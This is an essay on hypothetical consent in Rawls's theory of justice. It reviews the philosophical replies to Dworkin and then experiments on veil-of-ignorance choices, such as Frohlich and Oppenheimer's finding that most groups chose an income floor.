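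Stark separates the question of whether a political principle is justified from the questions of whether anyone must obey it and whether the state may enforce it. The Canadian government may be legitimate, yet an American living in the United States has no obligation to do military service for it. Hypothetical consent is meant to show only whether a principle is justified. Obligation and enforcement need some other basis, and Rawls supplies one in the natural duty of justice. If Dworkin's objection is that hypothetical consent cannot license coercion, Stark can accept it and keep her theory.

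Stark also denies that the hypothetical choice merely illustrates an argument that could be made without it. Principles for a whole society must be justifiable to everyone in it and cannot depend on a moral outlook that many members reject. She describes how theorists try to meet both requirements by asking what suitably idealized people would choose. Such people reason well and understand human needs, and in some versions they lack information that should not influence them. Actual people have reason to adopt whatever these idealized people would choose. On this account, the principles are just because the idealized people would choose them.

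This shows that hypothetical choice can be an essential part of an argument for a principle, but not that the argument gets its authority from the choice. The rich woman who prefers scheme A can still ask why she has reason to adopt what she would have chosen without knowing her class. The answer has to be that her class is irrelevant to justice, which is a moral claim about the conditions of the choice. Whether she has reason to follow the choice depends on whether that claim is true. Stark is right that, even if it is true, the woman may still need to work through the choice to find out what she has reason to do.

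Stark does not count this as a kind of consent. She thinks it somewhat misleading of Rawls to say that a society meeting his principles comes as close as a society can to being a voluntary scheme. If a surgeon operates on a patient against her will, the operation is not voluntary, even if she has an excellent reason to have it.

Dworkin's own theory of equality relies on a hypothetical choice, as Clayton (2015) points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*. It uses a hypothetical insurance scheme to compensate people who suffer from disability, ill health or a lack of marketable skills. This need not be inconsistent with his objection to Rawls. In 1973 he had allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to an independent argument, and his scheme starts from the separate claim that people should have equal resources. But he must still explain why his imagined conditions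 are the right ones, as he asked Rawls to do.

### Consent that expresses a person's commitments

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent more directly, though only for some purposes. He starts with an argument that it never does any work of its own. In the case of the unconscious patient, the argument runs:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
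2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as the fourth step but denies that the fifth follows. The patient might consent because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor does not need to know which. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would consent, whatever her reason, then the fact that she would consent explains why it is permissible in all these cases, which no single reason does. He adds that this defence may fail when theorists ask what people would consent to if they were rational, since that may already be asking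 whether their reasons are good.

Enoch then considers why consent matters. He imagines two unconscious patients who need blood but would refuse it if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man who is afraid of needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, even if the transfusion would be equally good for both. Her refusal expresses a religious commitment that she identifies with and that is central to who she is, whereas his comes from a fear he wishes he didn't have.

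Enoch concludes from such cases that autonomy involves two separate concerns: nonalienation, which is that a person's life should reflect her deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the final say. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but whether he has the salt is his decision, and what he would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant. Hypothetical consent can therefore serve nonalienation but not sovereignty.

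Political authority is largely about sovereignty, or who decides. A dictator who governed in complete harmony with the deep commitments of all his subjects would still be a dictator. So Enoch calls hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate authority "hopeless". He suggests that Dworkin's remark about contracts is so plausible because contracts, too, are mainly about sovereignty, but he is not sure the remark is a fair criticism of Rawls.

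Enoch's defence is hard to extend to the original position, even where sovereignty is not at issue. The unconscious Christian Scientist's hypothetical refusal matters because it comes from her religion. Behind Rawls's veil she would not know she had a religion, so her choice could not express it. She might also be deeply committed to treating other citizens as free and equal, and principles drawn from that commitment could express something central to her. But this repeats Freeman's reply, which works only if she actually has the commitment.

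### The missing act

None of these replies gives the parties' choice the force of a contract. They base the case for accepting the principles on people's convictions, a natural duty or the conditions of the choice instead. None of them refutes Dworkin's point about contracts, but that point is narrow. It concerns the absence of an agreement, and ignorance alone does not prevent an agreement from binding. If the owner of the painting had sold it on Monday for $100, he could not have undone the sale after his discovery on Tuesday. If the poker players had agreed on a rule before the deal, the player with the winning hand would have had to throw it in.

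An actual agreement on a principle behind a veil might therefore answer Dworkin, but at most for the people who made it. Stark, explaining Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, says that if people really deliberated behind the veil, the fairness of the procedure alone would make the outcome just. Experimenters can have a group deliberate and agree, though only behind a thin veil.

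## Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments: design and results

Dworkin objected that nobody had ever made the agreement Rawls describes. Participants in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments do make an agreement, but the two researchers began with a different problem, which was that Harsanyi had arrived at the average principle using a device similar to the one that led Rawls to the difference principle.

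### Rawls, Harsanyi and Hare

The British philosopher R. M. Hare offered a blunt explanation for such disagreements in a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*. He called it "a wide open question" how people in the original position would choose, because Rawls had removed so much of the information about them. If the stated conditions do not settle the choice, the philosopher's own intuitions or prejudices must settle it. Hare described the parties as "replicas of Rawls himself", with some altruism removed and a veil over their heads, so he was not surprised that they reached conclusions Rawls could accept.

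Frohlich and Oppenheimer identify two gaps that a theorist has to fill. The parties want more of every primary good, but Rawls does not say how much income would make up for a loss of power. The parties also know the general facts of economics and psychology, but social scientists disagree about what those facts are. Rawls and Harsanyi could have relied on different facts without noticing.

Hare's charge has some merit, since Rawls admitted that his reasoning was highly intuitive. But an experiment must also rely on intuitions. It replaces one philosopher's intuitions with those of hundreds of students and shows whether the students agree.

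Frohlich and Oppenheimer did not expect groups to agree on either Rawls's or Harsanyi's principle. They thought people would look for a compromise between caring for the poor, keeping what they earn and preserving incentives to work. The economists Roger Howe and John Roemer had already argued from a mathematical model that moderately cautious people would choose a guaranteed income floor with no limit above it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer guessed informally that groups would combine a floor with a limit on inequality.

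### The procedure

The experimenters recruited students from university classes, put them in groups of five and gave each a booklet describing four principles: the difference principle, the average principle, the floor-constraint principle and the range-constraint principle, which maximizes average income after limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. Anyone who chose a floor or a range constraint had to name a dollar amount. The students ranked the four principles and said how sure they were of the ranking, then did both again at three later points.

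The participants then worked through an example and had to pass a test on it before continuing. In the test, they had to identify which distribution in a new table of incomes each principle would select.

Participants then made four practice choices for real money. Each time, a participant looked at a table of four income distributions, chose a principle on her own and drew a slip of paper from a bag to find out her income class. She earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what she would have earned under the other principles. Someone who drew the lowest class in the first practice table received $1.30 if she had chosen the difference principle, but 60 cents if she had chosen the average principle. Participants could see the average income of each distribution, but the experimenters did not tell them how many people were in each class.

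Next, the five participants had to choose one principle together, for higher stakes and without a table. The experimenters had prepared a large set of distributions, each with five payoffs, and warned that these might not resemble those in the practice rounds. They would keep only the distributions that fitted the group's principle, take one, and assign each participant a payoff from it at random. Participants therefore could not work out what they would earn under a given principle, which made the veil somewhat thicker than in the worked example, where they knew the incomes and the odds.

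The discussion had to last at least five minutes and averaged about 25. Participants could propose other principles as long as these did not mention anyone by name. The discussion ended only when all five participants agreed, first aloud and then by secret ballot, that they had nothing to add. They then voted secretly on the principles two at a time. A principle won only if all five preferred it to every alternative. If no principle won, anyone could reopen the discussion.

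If a group never agreed, the experimenters picked one of the distributions at random. This was a mild penalty because the random distribution might be generous, so participants had little financial reason to give way just to reach agreement.

### A worked example

The booklet used this example to show how the principles work. Incomes are in dollars per household per year, and the second column gives each class's share of the population.

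| Income class | Share | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 32,000 | 28,000 | 31,000 | 21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | 27,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | 24,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | 13,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Low | 10% | 12,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| **Average** | | 20,750 | 19,150 | 19,850 | 18,050 |
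| **Range** | | 20,000 | 15,000 | 17,000 | 6,000 |

Each average weights every income class by its share of the population. For distribution 1, the average is 0.05 × 32,000 + 0.10 × 27,000 + 0.50 × 24,000 + 0.25 × 13,000 + 0.10 × 12,000 = 20,750.

The average principle selects distribution 1, and the difference principle selects distribution 4, where the poorest class gets the most. The other two principles depend on the figure a person names:

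- **Floor constraint:** A floor of $12,000 or less rules nothing out, so it selects distribution 1, just as the average principle does. A floor of $13,000 or $14,000 selects distribution 3. A floor of $15,000 leaves only distribution 4, the choice of the difference principle.
- **Range constraint:** A limit of $20,000 allows distribution 1, a limit of $17,000 selects distribution 3, and a limit of $15,000 selects distribution 2. A limit of $6,000 leaves only distribution 4.

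Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the floor from $14,000 to $15,000 and lowers the average by $1,800. People in the poorest tenth gain $1,000 each. The next quarter gain nothing, the middle half lose $2,000 each, and people in the two classes above them lose $4,000 and $10,000 each, respectively. At the experiment's rate of pay, a participant would give up 18 cents on average to raise her worst possible payoff from $1.40 to $1.50.

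Some of the practice tables made the difference principle look much more expensive. In the second, raising the floor from $12,500 to $13,000 cut the average from $19,200 to $14,800. In three of the four tables, the difference principle selected the distribution with the lowest average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer built the tables on the assumption that redistribution weakens incentives, and they list this assumption among the possible faults of their design. Participants may have learned from the tables that helping the poorest is costly. But groups in later experiments involving work and taxes skipped the practice choices, and 15 of the 18 still chose a floor constraint.

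### What the groups chose

The 98 experiments were held at the University of Manitoba in Canada, the University of Maryland and Florida State University in the United States, and Warsaw University in Poland. The experimenters imposed a principle in ten of them. In the other 88, the groups chose a principle themselves, and 83 of these groups had to choose unanimously.

Of those 83 groups, 76 agreed on a principle. All seven failures were in Poland, where the organizers mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. Frohlich and Oppenheimer blame the time limit. Their explanation is plausible, since every North American group that needed unanimity reached it. But only the Warsaw sessions had the limit, so the results can't separate its effect from other differences between Warsaw and the other sites. At least twelve Polish groups agreed despite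 the limit.

Five more groups decided by majority vote, which makes 81 groups that chose a principle:

| Principle | All 81 groups | The 63 groups without work and taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 63 (78%) | 48 (76%) |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Range constraint | 7 | 4 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The difference principle was almost as unpopular with individuals. In the first ranking, only 40 of 414 participants put it first, while 237 (57 percent) put the floor-constraint principle first. After the group decision, 17 of 409 participants ranked the difference principle first, and 287 (70 percent) ranked the floor-constraint principle first. Discussion strengthened support for a floor, but most participants had already preferred it in the first ranking, when they had read only a short description of the four principles and had not yet made any choice behind a veil.

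The recordings give some idea of why. Many participants worried about people going hungry or having no way out of poverty, and some added that poverty leads to crime, which costs everyone money. They also worried that a high floor would discourage work. They disliked the range constraint because it might stop them from becoming rich. One student wanted to be rich without having to feel that other people were hungry, and another was willing to support widows and orphans but thought rewards should follow education and effort. A floor with no ceiling gave both most of what they wanted.

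A few discussions went differently. In one group that chose the average principle, a student said he was looking down on society like "some kind of god" and judging what was best for it. He admitted that if he thought of himself as an individual in that society, he would choose a range constraint. Another member said she hoped she would not end up at the bottom.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that Rawls and Harsanyi were both wrong about what people would choose. This is fairer to Rawls than to Harsanyi, because Harsanyi's principle maximizes average utility and the experiment replaced it with average income. If an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, the scheme with the highest average income may not have the highest average utility. In the earlier example, scheme A has the highest average income. But if each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's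 well-being, B has the highest average utility. Measured in doublings from $1,000, the averages are 4.74 for A, 4.88 for B and 4.47 for C. A floor of $10,000 also selects B, so a group that chose that floor might be doing just what Harsanyi recommended.

The results gave less support to Howe and Roemer's explanation that people choose a floor because they are cautious. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no relationship between participants' attitudes to risk and their wish for a safety net. However, they measured those attitudes by asking what people would pay, or accept, for a lottery ticket with a $50 prize, and someone willing to gamble over $50 might still refuse to gamble with a lifetime's income.

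Hare's view of the choice fits the results better. He thought Rawls had shown only that people would insure themselves against disaster. People insure their houses because they could not afford to lose everything in a fire, but this does not mean they would give up any amount of money to make the worst outcome slightly better. If a society can afford a decent life for its poorest members, an income floor protects everyone from disaster and still lets people above it become much better off.

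### How high the floors were

Groups that chose a floor constraint also had to agree on the level of the floor, and they did. The floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, with more than half between $10,000 and $14,000. These figures include groups from the experiments with work and taxes but exclude two Maryland groups that defined their floor by a formula.

| Site | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor |
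|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The mean floors in North America are slightly above $10,000, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer take as a rough poverty line. The Polish mean is nearly twice as high. Groups whose members favoured redistribution in general, for example by agreeing that relative equality of wealth is a good thing, tended to set higher floors. These attitudes account for about 44 percent of the variation between groups, and attitudes and site together account for 57 percent. Age, family background and expected salary explained little.

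What a group has agreed to depends heavily on the level of the floor. In the worked example, all three North American means are below $12,000, so a floor set at any of them would lead to distribution 1, which the average principle also selects. No distribution in the example has a floor as high as the Polish mean. Under the rules for the group choice, a group that asked for an unattainable floor received the highest one available, which is what the difference principle selects. So a typical group in Maryland and a typical group in Warsaw could name the same principle and get different distributions, with the Maryland group getting the one Harsanyi's principle selects and the Warsaw group getting the one Rawls's selects.

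This comparison is rough, because it treats the Polish figures as dollars at face value and because groups were not thinking of the example when they set their floors. The practice tables also had poorer bottom classes. In three of the four, a floor of $11,000 would have ruled out the distribution with the highest average. Even so, the 78 percent who chose a floor constraint agreed on much less than one would expect from that figure.

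### Variants

Students dividing a few dollars might not choose as they would if their whole lives were at stake. The experimenters could not offer them a lifetime's income, so they tried to make the bad outcomes more vivid.

In one variant, the practice tables had lower floors and higher ceilings. In another, each participant received a $40 credit before the group discussion, and the group chose a principle for distributing losses from it. The possible final payments were the same as before, but psychologists had found that people react more strongly to losses than to gains. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected both changes to draw attention to the worst position and so make groups more likely to choose the difference principle. Some groups had both changes.

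Another variant tested whether participants were choosing a fair-sounding principle to please the experimenters. Its booklet did not mention justice, used the word "rules" instead of "principles", and described the experiment as a study of how committees divide gains and losses.

| Condition | Groups | Floor | Average | Range | Difference | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 34 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
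| Losses | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider spread of payoffs | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider spread and losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The floor-constraint principle was the most common choice in every condition, and none of the changes helped the difference principle. If anything, they helped the average principle. Only one of the 27 basic groups that reached agreement chose the average principle, compared with nine of the 36 groups in the other conditions. This difference could be due to chance, since most of these conditions had few groups and not all of them ran at every site. Still, the experimenters expected the opposite when they made the worst outcomes look worse.

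The changes had no statistically significant effect on how high the floors were. In Maryland, for example, the mean was $12,125 when the booklet mentioned justice and $12,413 when it did not. But each of these means comes from only four groups, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

The stakes stayed low in every variant, and participants could win about $40 for an hour or two of their time. The results show that people choose a floor when small sums are framed in different ways, but they don't show what people would choose if the sums were large.

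### Earlier papers and replications

Some of these results first appeared in two papers that Frohlich and Oppenheimer wrote with Cheryl Eavey. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), the three tested two claims they attributed to Rawls: that people would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. The philosophers Allard and Cova, in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, report that 25 of the 29 groups in the 1987 study chose a floor constraint and none chose the difference principle. They describe groups of four, though the experiments in the 1992 book used groups of five.

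The 1987 figure is 86 percent, and the book's is 78 percent. The two should not be combined, because the book includes research from the earlier papers. The book's count includes the one group that chose the difference principle, but the count that Allard and Cova report does not.

The Polish experiments began as a replication by researchers in Poland, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer count them among their 81 groups. The Polish results therefore support the claim that the result holds in different countries, but they add no evidence beyond those 81 groups. Douglas Bond and Jong Chul Park tested Rawls's theory in Korea and the United States in a separate study published in 1991.

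In Deck and colleagues' replication with AI agents, 29 of 33 groups chose a floor constraint and three failed to agree. Of the 34 human groups in the basic condition, 23 chose a floor and seven failed to agree, so Deck and colleagues conclude that the AI groups disagreed less. But the seven human groups that failed to agree were the Polish groups that had to vote after five minutes, and every human group that could keep talking reached agreement.

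## How real participants differ from Rawls's parties

Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded from their experiments that Rawls was wrong about what people would choose. Allard and Cova reply that Rawls worked out what his parties would choose and made no prediction about real people. They add that we can't infer how the parties would behave from how students behave. They describe the parties as rational egoists who have no principles of justice of their own and strongly dislike risk. This description is right except about risk, since the parties' caution comes from their situation rather than from a dislike of risk.

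A difference between parties and participants matters only if it affects what people choose or what their choice shows. These are the main candidates:

| Feature | Rawls's parties | Typical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Know nothing particular about themselves | Know everything except their share of the money |
| Odds | Unknown | Usually stated |
| Motives | Indifferent to one another | Self-interest mixed with views about fairness |
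| Stakes | Life prospects | A few dollars or euros |
| Goods | Liberties, opportunities, income, self-respect | Income |
| Permanence | For good | One session |
| Whom they choose for | A citizen they represent | Themselves |

### Self-knowledge

Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the judges cannot see who is playing. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, report that this has increased the proportion of women in orchestras, and they count it among the practices that partly do what Rawls's veil does. But the judges still know who they are, while Rawls's parties do not know who they are. Hertwig and colleagues accept that no real decision maker can be in the parties' position.

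Laboratory veils have the same limit. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, Hörisch (2008; published in 2010 under the name Schildberg-Hörisch) grants that participants will always know their sex and abilities, but adds that the veil can still be perfect with respect to payoffs, because participants don't know which payoff they will get and so can't favour themselves.

However, people can be partial without favouring themselves. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013), in *Whose Impartiality?*, compared people choosing behind a veil with outsiders who had nothing to gain. According to their 2010 working paper, the 192 participants were students at a German university. Three "veiled stakeholders" in each group received unequal endowments by an arbitrary procedure, without learning who had which. Each then proposed how to divide a further 180 units, worth €18, among the three positions.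 In the most unequal round the endowments were 0, 20 and 100 units, so anyone who wanted all three to finish with 100 had to propose 100, 80 and 0.

An outsider also made a proposal, for a fixed fee, and the experimenters chose one of the four proposals at random and carried it out. Some outsiders, the "detached observers", had a fixed endowment. Others, the "involved spectators", received a low, medium or high endowment as the stakeholders did, and knew which they had.

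The detached observers proposed equal final amounts in 68 percent of their decisions, the veiled stakeholders in 57 percent and the involved spectators in 54 percent. When involved spectators proposed unequal amounts, they tended to favour the stakeholder in their own position. Low-endowed spectators gave low-endowed stakeholders about 20 units more than detached observers did. The evidence for favouritism among medium- and high-endowed spectators is weaker.

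Self-interest cannot explain this, because the spectators' pay did not depend on their proposals. They seem to have sided with people who resembled them in one arbitrary respect they had just learned about. Participants in veil experiments have known their class, sex and religion for much longer, and hiding their future payoff does not stop them from sympathizing with people like themselves. This supports Rawls's decision to hide so much from the parties.

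An experimenter cannot make a participant forget who she is, but asking her to imagine being someone else may reduce how much that knowledge affects her choice. Allard and Cova describe a study that Karen Huang and colleagues ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which participants considered whether a doctor should give the last ventilator to a 65-year-old who arrived first or to a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Older participants were less willing than younger ones to favour the 25-year-old. This difference was much smaller among participants who had first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient, although they still knew their own age.

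### Known and unknown odds

Most experimenters state the odds, which Rawls withholds from the parties. Leong (2014), in *The Prince and the Pauper*, tried to test whether this matters. In an unpaid questionnaire, 195 participants imagined being one of two identical twins who have a chance to exchange positions. Twin A grew up in a rich neighbourhood and has a well-paid job, while twin B grew up in a poor one, dropped out of school and struggles to make ends meet. When participants had no information about which twin they would be, 60 percent thought the exchange fair, compared with 16 percent when they knew they were A and 72 percent when they knew they were B.

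Leong then stated the odds and asked how the twins should divide A's wealth of $1 million:

| Chance of being A | Equal split | $800,000 to A | $800,000 to B | Everything to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 34% | 22% | 40% | 4% |
| 80% | 24% | 55% | 15% | 6% |

The answers depend on the odds, so an experimenter who states the odds has probably influenced the result. But Leong asked about dividing the money only when the odds were known, and about the exchange only when the odds were unknown or certain. The questionnaire therefore does not show how people would divide the money behind a thick veil. Leong also calls the veil thicker when the chance of being A is 20 percent than when it is 80 percent, though participants know the odds exactly in both cases.

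In the middle row of the table, where the odds are even, giving $800,000 to A and giving it to B offer a self-interested person exactly the same gamble. Yet almost twice as many participants favoured B as favoured A, presumably because they thought the poor twin had a better claim.

Odds may matter less to people who are not choosing for themselves. Aguiar and colleagues describe a study by Stefan Traub and others in which participants acting as umpires, with no stake in the result, were only moderately averse to inequality. Their degree of aversion did not depend on what they knew about the probabilities.

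The method in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) depends on telling participants the odds. In one of its cases, the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would raise their chance of living from one in six to five in six. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, without the veil, and were more likely to approve of pushing than participants who had not done the exercise.

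Huang and colleagues found the same shift towards utilitarian answers in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real charitable donation. In the donation case, participants chose whether to give $200 to a charity that could cure one American of blindness or to a charity in India. According to Marketplace (2020), the veil group imagined a one-in-three chance of being an American who benefited and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian who benefited. They were more likely than the other participants to choose the charity in India.

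The arithmetic in the exercise, or seeing things from other people's point of view, might have caused the shift. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues ran a version of the self-driving car case with 735 participants. The car can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, and the control group imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups reasoned in similar ways, but the veil group gave more utilitarian answers afterwards. The effect therefore seems to depend on imagining an equal chance of being each person.

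Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that these findings support consequentialist ethics, the family of views that judge actions by their results. But the exercise gives participants the equal odds that Harsanyi assumed and Rawls rejected, and anyone who wants to survive will then choose whatever saves the most people. The average principle and the difference principle also don't conflict in these dilemmas. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst position is equally bad either way. In the ventilator case, participants were to assume that whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. The worst-off patient then dies at 25 if the older patient gets it and at 65 if the younger one does, so both principles favour the younger patient.

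Experimenters could easily withhold the odds, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer partly did for the group choice, but that would not guarantee that participants reason as Rawls thinks the parties would. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that cognitive biases about ambiguous risks, those with unknown probabilities, influence what people choose behind the veil. One participant may assume the worst and another even chances, and the experimenter will see only their choices.

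### Self-interest and concern for others

A party to the original position protects the worst-off only because she might be one of them, so all the impartiality in her choice comes from the veil. A participant who votes for an income floor may be protecting herself in the same way, or she may think that nobody should go hungry.

Hörisch designed an experiment to separate these motives. In each version, 12 euros were available to a person in role A, who could transfer some of them to role B, but every euro transferred became only 50 cents. The 167 students, at the University of Mannheim, each took part in two of three versions:

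- **Veil:** The student chose the transfer before learning whether she would be A or B, with even odds. Another student took the other role.
- **Risk:** She faced the same gamble, but nobody took the other role and the experimenter kept its share.
- **Known role:** She knew that she was A.

If A transfers *x* euros, A keeps 12 − *x* and B receives *x*/2. A student with an even chance of each role therefore expects (12 − *x* + *x*/2)/2 = 6 − *x*/4 euros. Transferring nothing gives the highest average, €6, but leaves her with nothing if she is B. Transferring €8, as the difference principle requires, guarantees her €4 in either role, so full insurance costs her a third of her expected earnings.

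The average transfers, in euros, were:

| | Known role | Risk | Veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.76 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 2.37 | 3.69 | 5.00 |
| All | 1.61 | 3.07 | 3.48 |

Both men and women transferred more when they did not know their role, but the risk version shows that insurance explains most of the change. On average, men transferred almost the same amount whether or not another person was involved. Women transferred €1.31 more when another person was involved, which suggests that they also cared about equality. Only 40 women took part in the veil version, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

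Individual students also changed their transfers more than the averages suggest. Of the 131 students who took part in both the veil and the risk versions, 44 percent transferred the same amount in each, 35 percent transferred more behind the veil and 21 percent transferred less. Nearly half of the men changed their transfer, but about as many lowered it as raised it. Some of these changes may have occurred because people often answer similar questions inconsistently.

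Only 14 percent of students chose equal payments behind the veil. Fourteen of those who did had not fully insured themselves in the risk version. Hörisch uses these students to answer a standard objection to Rawls, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose the difference principle. They show that people can also choose it out of concern for equality. But Rawls's parties lack that concern, so it does not help him derive the principle from what they would choose.

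Leong did not ask about gender or nationality, and argued that they should make little difference because they play no part in Rawls's description of the original position. Hörisch's results suggest that gender can make a difference in practice. Even if an experimenter could hide a participant's sex from her, it might still influence her choice, as an unnoticed taste for risk influences Levin's gambler.

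Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, found a similar mixture of motives at UCLA and Yale Law School. Their participants chose among gambles that affected only themselves, divided money openly with a stranger, and made choices behind a veil, with even odds of receiving either person's share. Kariv and Zame proved that someone with suitably consistent preferences who gives the stranger nothing when dividing money openly should choose behind the veil as she does in the gambles. Many of the selfish participants did, but a substantial number did not. The veil may have made them think about the stranger, or their preferences may not have been as consistent as the proof requires.

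Other evidence suggests that a veil can prompt people to think morally. According to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), several studies have found that people choose differently before and after learning their roles, though others have found mixed results or no effect. When the choices differ, people tend to be more generous before they know their roles. The paper's explanation is that mentioning uncertain roles awakens or strengthens a moral concern. If so, a laboratory veil both removes the information people need to favour themselves and reminds them of morality.

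Participants also bring views about desert. Allard and Cova report that Gregory Mitchell and colleagues asked people to choose among income distributions for societies that rewarded merit to different degrees. People chose in line with the difference principle when the link between merit and income was weak or moderate, but maximized efficiency when it was strong. One of Rawls's parties would have no reason to treat these societies differently unless the link affected her own prospects.

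### Reporting moral convictions

Suppose Ana believes in equal shares and would have cut the cake in half even if she had been allowed to choose first. The aunt can still expect equal pieces, but she cannot conclude that Ana cut evenly because Ben was going to choose.

Similarly, if participants choose a floor because they already think it fair, their choice does not show that self-interest and ignorance lead to a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants may well have chosen for this reason, since most already preferred a floor before choosing behind a veil. If someone then argues from their choice that a floor is just because impartial self-interest supports it, she is relying on a moral view the participants already held.

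An experimenter can reply that participants' moral views are what she wants to learn. *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* takes this approach. Before participants knew how much work they would do, they said how they would divide 105 Polish zloty among three people who had decoded one, two and four sheets. The paper treats the answers as "true justice preferences" because self-interest could not distort them. On this approach, the veil removes the influence of self-interest but leaves people's convictions about justice in place.

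Allard and Cova defend this use of the experiments by appealing to Rawls's own account of moral theory. In a 1974 article, *The Independence of Moral Theory*, he described moral theory as "a kind of psychology" that sets out the structure of people's moral conceptions. If many people firmly believe that a just society guarantees a minimum and otherwise rewards merit, his theory has to address that belief.

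This is a good reply, but it gives the experiments a different place in Rawls's argument. They now contribute to the later step, in which actual people compare the chosen principles with their own judgments, rather than testing whether Rawls reasoned correctly about what the parties would choose. A veil as thick as Rawls's would be unsuitable at that step, because people who did not know their moral convictions could not report them.

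Experiments can also remove self-interest from people's judgments without a veil. In Konow's *The Moral High Ground*, people judged real policy issues as either spectators or stakeholders, with different amounts of information. The spectators were unbiased, and giving stakeholders relevant information reduced their bias until it was no longer significant. Providing information may therefore work as well as withholding it.

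The veil does not fully filter out participants' attitudes to risk or their prejudices. Aguiar and colleagues found that veiled stakeholders who described themselves as willing to take risks proposed less equal distributions. A researcher could easily mistake this willingness to take risks for a belief that inequality is fair. Aguiar and colleagues found no significant relationship among the outsiders, who were not gambling, but they cannot rule one out, because the estimated effects were only somewhat smaller and there were far fewer outsiders.

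### Stakes and permanence

The parties' choice will govern a person's whole life. Hörisch's participants earned about €16 on average and Aguiar and colleagues' about €15.

Nobody in these experiments faced the kind of unacceptable result that Rawls's argument from maximin depends on. More than a quarter of Hörisch's participants transferred nothing behind the veil, risking a payment of zero for a chance of €12. This does not contradict Rawls, but the same gamble with people's freedom or livelihood would be much more troubling for his argument.

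The effect of the size of the stakes is unclear. Making the worst outcomes more vivid did not increase support for the difference principle in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's variants. But Hörisch reports that 65 to 83 percent of participants chose it in Mitchell and colleagues' study, where nobody's pay depended on the choice. People may find it easier to put the worst-off first when it costs them nothing, but that study differed from the paid experiments in too many other ways to be sure this explains the result.

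Experimenters could offer larger sums, especially in countries where the same money buys more, but no ethics committee should let them expose participants to outcomes as bad as those Rawls has in mind.

Experimenters could reduce hasty answers by giving participants more rounds and more time to reflect. Aguiar and colleagues' participants made 12 decisions each and proposed more equal distributions as the rounds went on, so a person's first choice is not always the one she would settle on. But participants would still not be making a permanent choice, since the principle no longer binds them once they leave the experiment.

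### Liberties, opportunities and income

Rawls ranks the equal liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second and the difference principle third. Most experimenters distribute only money, so their participants never have to decide whether a higher income is worth a loss of liberty.

Bruner (2018), in *Decisions behind the veil*, added fair equality of opportunity and designed the experiment to detect a strict ranking, in which the second principle matters only when options tie on the first. Bruner found wide support for both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, but participants put utilitarianism first. Rawls puts fair equality of opportunity first and would not allow a loss of it for the sake of greater total welfare.

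So including a second good did not make participants' choices more like those Rawls expected. But Rawls gives priority to opportunity partly because people shut out of good positions lose not only the pay but also the chance to develop and use their abilities. An opportunity in a laboratory gives participants little chance to do that.

People may also treat harms differently from money. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants decided whether to assign harm to one person or spread a larger total across a group. They spread it in 59 percent of trials, which protects the person who would otherwise suffer most. Yet Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups almost never chose the difference principle for income. The comparison is only suggestive, because the harm study had no veil and its participants chose for other people.

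Experimenters can add opportunities and mild harms to their designs, but they cannot put basic liberties at risk. A participant may say she would give up the right to vote for a higher income, but she will keep that right whatever she says.

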